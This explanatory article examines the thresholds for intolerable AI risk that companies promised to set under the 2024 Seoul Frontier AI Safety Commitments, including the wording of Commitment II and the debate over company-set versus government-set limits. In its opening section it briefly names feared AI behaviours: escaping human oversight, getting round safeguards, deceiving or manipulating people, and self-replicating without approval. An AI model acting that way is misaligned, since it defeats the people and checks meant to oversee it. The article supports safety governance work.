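# Company-defined thresholds for intolerable risk under the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

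## What is a risk threshold, and what was agreed in Seoul?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises about how companies develop and release the most advanced AI models. Sixteen companies made them on 21 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted. Each company promised, among other things, to state the point at which the risk from its models would be intolerable. Such a point is a threshold, which is a limit that an organisation sets in advance and beyond which it must either protect a model better or stop developing or releasing it.

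The promises apply only to frontier AI, which the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) defines as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that can perform many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A general-purpose model can answer questions, write software and summarise documents, unlike an older system that could only play chess. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples at the time. They also noted that an earlier British definition had compared models with "today's most advanced models". Without "today's", the frontier moves whenever a better model appears, so older models can drop out of scope.

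### The harms at issue

On the second day of the AI Seoul Summit, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union described two kinds of severe risk in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). A model might give meaningful help to terrorists or other non-state groups who want to make, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. It might also escape human oversight by getting round its safeguards, deceiving or manipulating people, or copying itself and adapting without approval.

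Companies usually add cyberattacks to the list, such as attacks on power grids or other critical infrastructure. METR, a non-profit that studies the dangerous capabilities of advanced models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The dangers it found most often were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. Automating AI research does no direct damage, but it could speed up AI development so much that people can no longer manage it.

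In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), Anthropic described severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model, that would not have happened without it. The last condition matters because a model that repeats what any search engine would turn up adds little danger, however alarming the subject. The danger depends on uplift, which is the extra help a model gives a person towards a harmful goal, compared with what they could do without it.

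Some researchers find this list too short. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) include large-scale discrimination, misinformation and economic disruption among the risks that could become intolerable. They worry that a focus on spectacular misuse lets companies avoid responsibility for slower damage to society, and they point out that intolerable risk has no common definition. The company thresholds discussed below mostly concern spectacular harms.

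### Why fix the limit beforehand

A company could also wait until it has built and tested a model before deciding whether it is safe enough. Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, warn that by then the company has strong incentives to argue that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. A limit it wrote down earlier is harder to argue away. It also ties the test result to a decision, so the company cannot simply ignore a worrying estimate.

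Another, more practical reason is that some dangers begin before release. Anthropic distinguishes the risks of deploying a model from those of merely possessing it. Thieves might steal a model that can help to build weapons, or a model might escape while the company is still using it internally. A limit that applies only at launch comes too late to prevent either. Companies also need advance warning, because strong protection against theft takes time to build and some safeguards may need research that nobody has done yet.

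Setting the limit early has drawbacks. AI companies have to write rules for systems that no one has built, which Anthropic likened to "building the airplane while flying it". Laboratory biosafety rules, by contrast, deal at their highest levels with pathogens that already exist. Koessler and colleagues also concede that a company that can no longer adjust the limit has more reason to produce a low estimate of the risk instead.

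### Four kinds of threshold

Thresholds differ in what they measure. The definitions below are broadly those of Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), who asked 166 experts for their views in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*.

A *capability threshold* describes something that a model can do or help a person do. One example, from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), is the ability to significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats. Evaluators test the model on tasks to judge how close it is to the threshold. If the model reaches it, the company must add safeguards before continuing. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies.

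A *risk threshold* sets a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. Other industries have used such limits for decades. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler and colleagues, who collected these examples, sketch a possible AI version, in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. When they wrote, no AI company appeared to have adopted a clear risk threshold.

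A *training-compute threshold* is an amount of computation used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is classed as having "systemic risk", and its provider takes on extra duties. A US executive order, since rescinded, set a similar threshold at 10^26. Computation is easy to measure, and a company can forecast it before training starts. But it is a weak guide to what a particular model will be able to do, so regulators have used it mainly to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

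A *red line* marks a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, whereas a capability threshold allows a company to proceed once it has added enough protection. In March 2024 a group of Western and Chinese scientists, meeting as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, proposed several red lines. One of them ruled out AI systems that can replicate or upgrade themselves unless people explicitly approve and take part.

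The first three kinds of threshold are related. The amount of computation gives a rough idea of a model's capabilities, and the capabilities give a better but still imperfect idea of the risk. The risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and can get access to it, and on how well society has prepared its defences. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the most principled of the three because they are defined in terms of risk itself, which is what everyone cares about. But because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable, they would not base a decision on a risk threshold alone. They advise companies to decide first how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and make day-to-day decisions mainly by testing for those capabilities.

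Different documents use the same terms differently. OpenAI called its thresholds "risk thresholds" but defined them by what a model can do. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, welcomed the Seoul commitments as an agreement to set "red lines", but she meant points at which development would be too dangerous "without adequate mitigation", which is closer to a capability threshold. Schuett and colleagues note that even "capability threshold" has no settled meaning. Some practitioners treat the required safeguards as part of the threshold, while others mean the capability alone and regard the safeguards as the response to it. The Seoul commitments let companies choose among several of these measures.

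### Company thresholds before Seoul

In 2023, before the summit, METR proposed that AI companies publish what they would do as their models became more dangerous, and the first company did so that September. These documents go by many names, but *safety framework*, the term in the Seoul text, covers them all. A typical one sets out the company's thresholds and explains how and when the company will test for them. It describes how the company will protect a model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which are needed to run the model) and prevent misuse after release. It usually also lists the conditions for halting development or release and identifies who inside the company oversees all this.

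Anthropic's policy of 19 September 2023 was the first, and it set out a series of AI Safety Levels loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels. Anthropic placed its model of the time, Claude 2, on the second level, for models that show early signs of dangerous capabilities but do not yet pose a significant risk of catastrophe. A model would reach the third level if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could replicate itself. Such a model needed stronger security and had to pass intensive testing by experts before release. The company promised to pause if the safeguards were not ready. It left the fourth level undefined, but promised to define the tests for it before training any third-level model.

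OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) three months later. It graded its models as low, medium, high or critical in each of four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below after safeguards, and would develop it further only if it scored high or below. For weapons, a medium model gave useful help to experts in the field, while a high one could let someone with an introductory undergraduate biology course create a known threat. OpenAI described its levels as speculative and expected to refine them.

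Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the summit. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) describes how the company's researchers identified ways a model could cause severe harm, then looked for the minimum capabilities it would need to play a part, which they called Critical Capability Levels. Separate tests would give warning before a model reached one of these levels. The company aimed to repeat the tests after every sixfold increase in its models' effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. If a model triggered a warning before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause development or release, "or implement additional protocols" such as more precise tests. That alternative gave it more discretion than Anthropic's promise to pause.

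Of the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul, only these three had already published detailed policies, according to the first edition of the comparison, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). They had written their own thresholds, but with official encouragement. The British government had been promoting a similar idea called "responsible capability scaling", and Anthropic welcomed its support in a statement titled *Responsible Capability Scaling*. The Seoul commitments extended the practice to companies that had not yet adopted it.

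### The summit of 21 and 22 May 2024

The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen companies that signed the commitments on the first day. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Signatories without a safety framework agreed to publish one before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to take advice on their thresholds from "trusted actors", including their own governments where appropriate. On the second day, ministers separately agreed to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify shared thresholds for severe risk, and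 they hoped to have proposals ready for Paris. China took part in that day's discussions but did not sign the ministers' statement, although Zhipu.ai had signed the companies' commitments.

The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese firms, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. This brought the total to twenty companies. By METR's count, twelve of them had published a safety framework by December 2025. Of the other eight, IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, according to the running list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The remaining six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu, had published none.

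When the summit closed, Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said that companies would establish "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models" and that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe" (UK Government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 2024). Companies and governments would both set thresholds for the same models, but only the companies could stop a release by keeping to their own.

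## What did the wording on thresholds require of each company?

The wording on thresholds is a single paragraph, Commitment II of the eight that the UK Government published on 21 May 2024. In it, each company promises to set thresholds and check its models against them. In choosing and presenting the thresholds, the company should take outside advice, keep to international agreements, explain how it decided and give examples. The UK Government has since updated its page only to add signatories, so the four companies that joined in February 2025 agreed to the same wording as the first sixteen.

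### "Will" and "should"

Commitment II is one of five commitments that follow the words "They will". Its first sentence therefore reads, in effect, "They will set out thresholds", and the same "will" applies to its second sentence, on checking models. The other three sentences contain "should".

People who draft international texts choose between these words carefully. The *Guide to climate negotiations terminology* (Duvic-Paoli, Madariaga and colleagues, 2024) explains that "shall" can create an obligation, while "will" makes a promise and "should" a recommendation. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, also treat "should" as a recommendation in the rules for their own documents (ISO/IEC, 2021).

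The Seoul text does not use "shall", which fits British practice for documents that are not legally binding. In *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions*, Hill (2024), a treaty lawyer and consultant to the British foreign office, recommended that such documents use "will" instead of "shall" and "commitments" instead of "obligations". Hill also listed "undertake" as treaty language. The Seoul companies do "undertake" to develop their models responsibly, but "in accordance with the following voluntary commitments", which leaves little room for a legal duty.

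By these conventions, a company that sets thresholds without any outside advice has ignored a recommendation but kept its promise. The wording of Commitment V suggests that this holds even if a company skips everything the text recommends about how to keep the promise. There the drafters followed a "should" sentence by returning to "They will" for a promise to take account of best practice and international standards. They could have done the same for outside advice in Commitment II. The recommendations still put some pressure on the companies, which agreed to them in public and can be criticized for ignoring them.

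### What a company promises

To "set out" a threshold is to state it, and the companies promised to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Under Commitment VII, they must be transparent with the public except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". A company might use this exception to withhold a test question about biological weapons that would be useful to a terrorist. It could hardly withhold all its thresholds, because then it would not have set any out.

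The thresholds concern "severe risks", but the text does not define the term or list the dangers it covers. Ministers gave examples the next day, but in a separate statement that the companies did not sign. A company could leave out cyberattacks, for example, without contradicting the wording.

The phrase "unless adequately mitigated" allows a company to release a model that has crossed a threshold if its safeguards are good enough. The company also decides what counts as adequate.

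In Commitment II, a threshold describes how dangerous a model would be without adequate safeguards. Under Commitment IV, however, companies should continue only if they judge that "residual risks would stay below the thresholds", and residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards. The difference matters most for capability thresholds. A filter that blocks dangerous answers makes a model safer to release, but it cannot bring the model back below a capability threshold, because the underlying model can still do everything it could before. A company with only capability thresholds therefore also needs a standard for how much risk may remain once safeguards are in place. The companies' promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below the thresholds is only as strict as the thresholds and that standard.

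The phrase "would be deemed intolerable" does not specify who decides. A law firm's summary, Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), describes the risks as those deemed intolerable "by it", meaning by each company. This is the natural reading, since the company sets out the threshold and explains how it decided. Fran Bennett, then interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, understood the arrangement in the same way and called it "problematic", as Jackson (2024) reported in *AI Seoul Summit*. The phrase could also mean that a company must estimate what the public or its government would find intolerable, but the only guidance on how to do this is the advice to consult "trusted actors".

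Each company also promises to assess whether a model has breached a threshold and to monitor how close it is to doing so. A single pass-or-fail test cannot show that a model is approaching a threshold, so a company needs a scale or an earlier warning point, and it has to repeat the measurement as the model improves. The text does not specify a timetable or particular tests. Under Commitment I, companies should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", but they may carry out the whole assessment themselves.

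### Whose advice, and how much of it

A company should define its thresholds "with input from trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate". Each part of this phrase leaves the company some freedom.

A company does not need approval from those who give input, and it need not follow their advice or publish it. But the advice must concern the thresholds and arrive while the company is still defining them. A government institute that tests a finished model against existing thresholds provides useful evidence, but this falls under the outside help covered by Commitment I, not input on defining thresholds.

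The commitments do not define "trusted actors", and it is unclear who has to trust them. The phrase also appears in Commitment VII, under which companies should give trusted actors the details they cannot make public. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, gave home governments as the main example, and suggested that companies tell them before training whether they expect a new model to approach a threshold. Trusted actors receive information under Commitment VII but give advice under Commitment II, so they need not be the same people in both. The wording allows companies to take advice on thresholds from an independent evaluator, a university biologist, a foreign government or a consultant they pay.

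Home governments are the only trusted actors that Commitment II names, and it adds "as appropriate" after naming them. Duvic-Paoli and colleagues count this phrase among those that weaken a text, and the commitment is already weakened by "should". The phrase probably applies only to the governments, because no comma separates it from them. On that reading, a company should always consult trusted actors, but should include its home government only when appropriate.

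Commitment II does not specify who judges what is appropriate. The drafters explicitly gave governments such a judgement in Commitment I, which mentions evaluations by "other bodies their governments deem appropriate". Commitment II has no similar wording, so the judgement falls to the company.

### Three invented companies

A company that asks only a private evaluation firm for advice on its thresholds, and never approaches its government, would probably satisfy the wording. The firm can count as a trusted actor, and the company may decide that its government's input was not appropriate. A strict reader could object that "actors" is plural and the company consulted only one.

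Suppose Birch sends its draft thresholds to its government, officials reply that they are too lax, and Birch publishes them unchanged. Birch has also followed the wording, as long as it considered the advice before rejecting it. If it had already decided to ignore the advice when it asked, it hardly defined its thresholds "with input" from anyone. Outsiders would struggle to tell which of these happened, because Birch does not have to reveal what the officials wrote.

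The companies committed more firmly to disclosing any outside involvement than to having any. Cedar, for example, consults nobody and admits this in its safety framework. It has not followed the recommendation to seek input, so it cannot claim to have met Commitment II in full. It has kept Commitment VIII, however, under which companies explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their models' risks, the adequacy of their safety framework and whether they are keeping to it. The words "if at all" allow a company to answer that outsiders take no part. If Cedar had not disclosed this, it would have broken a promise, because Commitment VIII comes under the words "They will".

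### Explanations and examples

Under the Seoul commitments, a company should explain how it decided on its thresholds. A good explanation would describe the harms the company considered, the evidence it used, the people it consulted and the amount of risk it was prepared to accept. A much less detailed explanation, such as a statement that the company's safety team chose the thresholds after discussion, would also satisfy the wording. The text only recommends that companies explain their original choice. In the introduction, however, they promise that if their approach evolves, they "will provide transparency on this, including their reasons".

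The company should also give "specific examples of situations" in which its models would pose intolerable risk. An example might be a person with no laboratory training who uses a model over several weeks to produce and spread a known virus. Naming only a subject, such as biological weapons, would not be enough. Specific examples make it easier to interpret the vaguer words in a threshold, such as "significant" or "meaningful" help.

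### The closing definitions

The Seoul text defines a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters. Eleven of the twenty signatories have their headquarters in the United States. Of the summit's two hosts, South Korea is home to two signatories and the United Kingdom to none. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company Google signed the commitments, so its home government is presumably the American one. British officials can still advise any of the companies as trusted actors.

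Another definition lets a company base a threshold on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people will use the model, "other relevant risk factors", or a combination of these. One company might choose the ability to help a beginner make a virus, while another might choose a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance that its model contributes to a major attack. Training compute is not on the list, but it could count as another relevant factor. The footnote markers in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that reproduces the text, show that this definition applies to the word "thresholds" in Commitment II.

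The same footnote ends: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." A threshold such as "the model becomes too dangerous" would fail this test, because nobody could say what evidence would show whether it had been breached. The sentence does not specify who should be able to make the assessment. The company must be able to, since it has promised to check its own models, but the wording leaves open whether outsiders should be able to as well. The sentence also uses "should" again, which makes it a recommendation rather than a requirement.

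None of these definitions affects how high a threshold is. The forum post welcomed the commitments as nearly the best possible, but pointed out that they don't settle where the thresholds lie or whether the safeguards are sufficient. It warned that a company could write "a basically meaningless" policy and people might not notice. ISO/IEC rules for technical standards are stricter. They allow a standard for a complex product to ask suppliers for performance data instead of fixing the performance, except where health and safety are at stake. When a standard leaves a value to the supplier, it must specify how to measure that value. The Seoul text concerns safety, but it leaves both the value and the method of measurement to the company.

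### Which international agreements?

Thresholds should also "align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". Commitment II does not list these agreements. The following day, the ministers at the AI Seoul Summit mentioned some possible candidates: human rights law, the two conventions that ban chemical and biological weapons, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540.

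The two weapons conventions fit best because all six countries where signatories have their headquarters have joined both. Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups, is closer to the danger that AI companies worry about. But it falls outside the strict wording because it is a Security Council decision, not an agreement that governments join. Human rights treaties would apply unevenly. The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, while China has only signed it, so the recommendation would cover Anthropic's thresholds but not Zhipu's.

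It is unclear what alignment with the weapons conventions would involve. The conventions forbid states to develop, produce or stockpile the weapons, but do not specify how much help a computer program may give. On a modest interpretation, a company should have a threshold for chemical and biological weapons and should not knowingly let its models help make them.

A more demanding interpretation would require company thresholds to follow the reasoning behind the conventions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea of intolerable AI risk partly to arms control, where some risks call for prohibition "rather than managed mitigation". By that reasoning, a model able to give serious help with a weapon the conventions prohibit would be unacceptable whatever its safeguards. This is hard to reconcile with the phrase "unless adequately mitigated", so the modest interpretation fits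 the text better. Neither interpretation gives guidance on cyberattacks or on models that escape human control.

### How others reported the wording

Several accounts of Commitment II made it sound firmer than it is. In its press release on the day, the UK Government said that companies "will take input" from trusted actors, which presented a recommendation as a promise, though it kept the words "as appropriate". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) states that signatories "must" set thresholds, and Raman and colleagues wrote that the companies are "required" to define them. The text does more than recommend setting thresholds, but the companies took this on voluntarily.

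Raman and colleagues wrote that both the companies' commitments and the ministers' statement require reporting on how trusted actors were involved. The ministers' statement contains no such requirement and does not use the phrase "trusted actors". Commitment VIII includes the qualifier "if at all", so a company can satisfy it by reporting that no external actors were involved. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a Canadian non-profit, omitted this qualifier when it summarised Commitment VIII as meaning that external actors "should be engaged".

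Other reports suggested that governments would help set the thresholds. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* had the subheading "AI Risk Thresholds to Be Decided in France" and referred to "agreed-upon thresholds". The companies had promised to publish their own thresholds before the French summit, and the magazine may have mistaken this deadline for a plan to decide them there. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* described thresholds "developed in concert with their home governments", but omitted the qualification "as appropriate". Governments did plan to work on shared thresholds, but under the separate ministers' statement.

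Tech Monitor came closer to the wording when it reported that nobody had agreed a common and precise definition of the thresholds. It also reported that companies had pledged to take input from outside parties such as governments or independent watchdogs, although the commitments say only that they "should" do so.

### A checklist for Commitment II

Commitment II and its footnote contain seven points for a company to meet. Each company has promised to meet the first two, and the other five are recommendations.

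1. It has stated thresholds for the severe risks that its models could pose.
2. It assesses whether each model has crossed a threshold and monitors how close the model is.
3. It took advice from trusted actors while defining the thresholds, including its home government where appropriate.
4. Its thresholds are consistent with the relevant international agreements that its home government has joined.
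5. It explains how it decided on the thresholds.
6. It gives specific examples of situations in which its models would pose intolerable risk.
7. It has worded each threshold so that someone can assess whether a model has crossed it.

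## Why let each company draw its own line?

Commitment II lets each company decide how high to set its thresholds. The UK Government's text contains no direct argument for this arrangement. It mentions "the evolving state of the science in this area", but as a reason companies may later change their approach. Supporters of company thresholds also start their argument from the evolving science. Much of their published case comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members in June 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

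### The case for company thresholds

In 2024 nobody could say with much confidence which capabilities would let a model cause a catastrophe, or how likely one was. Koessler and colleagues noted that there were few past incidents to learn from, that the reasons AI systems fail were poorly understood, and that accounts of how a capability leads to harm were sketchy. A government that fixed a common threshold then would have had to guess where to set it.

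The companies also had to rely on weak science, which makes every threshold less reliable and does not by itself favour a company's threshold over a government's. A company accepts some risk whenever it releases a model, whether or not anyone writes the decision down. It might, for example, accept a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues say that if choosing how much risk to accept will be difficult, people should start discussing it sooner.

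Companies also build and release their models in different ways. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) partly attributes the variation between company policies to "different development and deployment contexts". Meta, for instance, considers whether it will keep a model under its own control, release it to a limited group or publish its weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards, so a capability that is tolerable behind a company's filters may be intolerable in a model with published weights.

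This is a good reason for companies to use different safeguards, and perhaps different capability thresholds, but a weaker reason for them to accept different amounts of risk. An epidemic is equally bad whichever company's model helped to start it, and a common limit on harm could still account for how each model is released.

Another argument is that companies know their models best. They test them before anyone else and can see how customers use them. Koessler and colleagues accept this but point out that governments know more about who wants to misuse AI, what those people are capable of and where society is vulnerable. Judging whether a model makes a biological attack more likely requires both kinds of knowledge. So a company should help set the threshold, but its expertise is not enough to justify letting it decide alone.

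A common threshold set too early might also be wrong and hard to correct. Thresholds based on training compute show how this could happen. Schuett and colleagues report that 14 of the 45 participants in a 2024 OECD public consultation on AI thresholds warned that compute thresholds can soon go out of date, partly because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of less computation.

Koessler and colleagues think a rule that prescribes a particular test or filter may soon be obsolete. A limit on the probability of a given harm instead leaves companies free to find better safeguards and rewards them for finding cheaper ones. But the regulator then needs enough expertise to check each company's risk estimates, and may have to produce its own.

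Variety may also help better methods emerge. Most companies began with a list of dangerous capabilities, but Meta began with catastrophic outcomes and worked back to the scenarios in which a model could cause them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls this approach a promising compromise between existing kinds of threshold. If a government had imposed a single format in 2024, Meta might never have tried this approach.

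But people can learn from such experiments only if they can compare the results. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that companies measure added risk against different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models, so two companies can both say that a new model adds little risk and mean different things.

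A common threshold would not have to stop companies from experimenting with their own. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common minimum with a shared way of measuring it. Any company could still adopt stricter thresholds.

### The comparison with aviation and nuclear power

In aviation and nuclear power, public authorities set numerical limits on risk, and some people want to do the same for AI. At the American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour, a fleet flying 50 million hours a year would have a failure that prevented safe flight and landing about once every 20 years.

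Engineers can calculate such a small number from the failure rates of an aircraft's parts. No manufacturer could confirm it by flying the aircraft and waiting. If three independent systems each fail once in a thousand flight-hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. For this calculation, engineers need to know how often each part fails and whether the failures are independent.

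If a British nuclear plant's risk is between the two limits, one in 10,000 and one in a million per plant-year, the operator must keep it "as low as reasonably practicable". This means making improvements until the cost of any further ones would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Regulators can apply these limits because they know what to count, such as flight-hours or plant-years. For American nuclear plants, they consider the risk to individuals within one mile and to the population within 50 miles. An AI model has no obvious equivalent. It may correct an essay and answer a chemist's questions in the same minute, and any harm could occur anywhere in the world. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period might suit AI companies' business cycle, but it would miss a terrorist who needed several years to develop a biological weapon.

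Estimating the risk is harder still. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts aviation, where regulators have plenty of data and understand how things fail, with AI, which has little history and may fail in ways nobody has seen before. Aviation rules also deal mainly with accidents, whereas AI companies worry more about deliberate misuse, where an attacker will search for the weakest safeguard. A company also cannot simply remove dangerous biological knowledge, because the same knowledge that can help make a weapon can help discover a drug.

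Some of these difficulties have answers. One common objection is that general-purpose AI, like electricity, has so many uses that no developer could foresee or take responsibility for all the consequences. Koessler and colleagues reply that this problem already exists in law, which does not hold people liable for everything they help to cause. A regulator could limit an AI threshold to single events that cause large-scale harm, and to cases where there is no other company that adapted the model and could take the blame.

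At the Paris summit in February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together people from AI companies and from the nuclear and aviation industries. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit* (2025) reports that some participants doubted whether numerical thresholds like those used in aviation would work for a technology as new and fast-changing as AI. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed thresholds for it.

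That is a good reason to start the discussion, but a usable number may take much longer. Koessler and colleagues cite American nuclear safety goals from 1983, about 25 years after the country's first full-scale nuclear power station opened. The aviation circular containing the one-in-a-billion figure dates from 1988.

However, regulators have not always needed a long accident record to decide what level of risk was acceptable. The American nuclear regulator looked at the risks of coal, the main alternative to nuclear power for generating electricity. Maritime regulators borrowed a ratio of risk to benefit from aviation. A government could choose a tolerable level of AI risk in much the same way today, but it would struggle to find out whether a particular model exceeded it.

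But a company would struggle just as much. The lack of reliable estimates is a reason to be wary of numerical limits, whoever sets them, and it does not show that companies should choose the thresholds. In both older industries, public authorities set the limits and companies have to meet them.

### The case against company thresholds

A company earns money by releasing models, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a biological attack or a failed power grid. This gives the company a reason to set its thresholds high and, later, to underestimate how close a model has come to them.

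Companies also have selfish reasons to be careful, because a disaster could bring lawsuits and ruin their reputations. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth, and the damage to everyone else could be far greater. Governments have conflicts of interest too. They may want their own country's AI industry to win, and companies may gain too much influence over the officials who regulate them. These conflicts are a good reason to involve people besides officials, but they don't remove the company's own conflict of interest.

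Even a company with no conflict of interest would have to decide how much danger to impose on people who have not agreed to it. Tests can show roughly how much a model would help an attacker, but not whether faster drug discovery is worth a slightly higher chance of a pandemic, how much weight future generations deserve, or how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to make these choices.

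The Frontier Model Forum concedes much of this. It says that companies can be open about their thresholds and how they chose them, but that deciding which risks are worth the benefits "requires inclusive public discourse" and suitable governance structures. The Forum's members had an interest in it claiming more for the companies, which makes the concession somewhat more credible.

One could reply that governments haven't agreed on an answer either. Koessler and colleagues found that the highest acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The risk level that British authorities call unacceptable for companies transporting dangerous substances is 100,000 times higher than the Swiss level for tunnels and fixed installations.

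Still, voters can remove a government that tolerates too much risk, and regulators can consult the public before they choose a limit. Most people have no such influence over an AI company's thresholds. Thresholds set by national governments would only partly solve this problem, because a model developed in California can harm people in Kenya, most of whom can't vote in American elections.

Competition creates another problem, because a company that keeps a strict threshold while its rivals do not may lose customers without making the world much safer. Anterola and colleagues argue that this puts pressure on strict companies to match the weakest threshold in the field. The pressure is greater when outsiders cannot compare thresholds, because a lax company can then claim to be as careful as the rest. Anthropic has called safety "a collective action problem", in which the overall danger depends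 on what several developers do.

By mid-2025, some companies had policies that let their safeguards depend on what rivals did. OpenAI could relax its safeguards if another company released a similarly capable model without comparable protection. Google warned that it might adopt some measures only if others did too. Anthropic could reconsider the safeguards it required if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection.

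Under these clauses, OpenAI would first have to confirm that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic promised to stay more cautious than the other developer and to press for regulation. Even so, a company that only has to be safer than its least careful rival can lower its standards whenever that rival does.

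Risk can also grow without anyone crossing a threshold. Suppose each company will release a model only if it adds less than one percentage point to the yearly chance of a major cyberattack, compared with the models already available. If ten companies in turn release models that each add 0.9 points, the chance rises by nine points even though every company has kept to its limit. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". European transport regulation also compares new systems with existing ones, as Ziosi and colleagues note, but it requires a new system to introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art, whereas the companies in this example may each add a little.

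The Frontier Model Forum defends flexible baselines on the grounds that a fixed standard "could handicap development" if other companies proceed with weaker safeguards, and that companies might be unable to sustain one without industry-wide or international rules. This explains why a single company hesitates to bind itself, but it is also one of the better arguments for a common threshold, which would bind its rivals as well.

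### What the experts preferred

Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts on 98 statements about thresholds in September and October 2024, and published the results in August 2025. They invited 379 people, and 166 took part. Respondents rated each statement from -2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Five statements concerned who should set thresholds.

| Who should set thresholds? | Average score |
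|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others | +1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | -0.03 |
| Governments alone | -0.42 |
| Companies alone for now, but eventually governments | -1.03 |
| Companies alone | -1.43 |

Of all the statements in the survey, the experts disagreed most with the one that companies alone should set thresholds. The statement that companies should set them now and governments later had the second-lowest score. The experts also rejected government control, though less firmly, and were neutral on average about sharing the task, for example by having companies choose thresholds within outer bounds set by governments. They strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (+1.54).

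The respondents disagreed (-0.67) that there should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk. They wanted different thresholds for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage (+1.22), and wanted countries to set thresholds in similar ways as far as possible (+1.14). Someone who wanted one worldwide limit for deaths and another for economic damage would also have rejected a single threshold, so the respondents' disagreement does not show that they wanted each company to choose its own.

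The sample limits what can be concluded from these scores. Invitations went to 268 members of an OECD network of AI policy experts and 111 AI researchers outside it. Fewer than half of those invited took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in regulation. Nearly half of those who gave their location lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. About a fifth worked in the private sector, which includes many firms that do not build frontier models. Schuett and colleagues listed five statements on which private-sector respondents differed notably from the others, and none concerned who should set thresholds.

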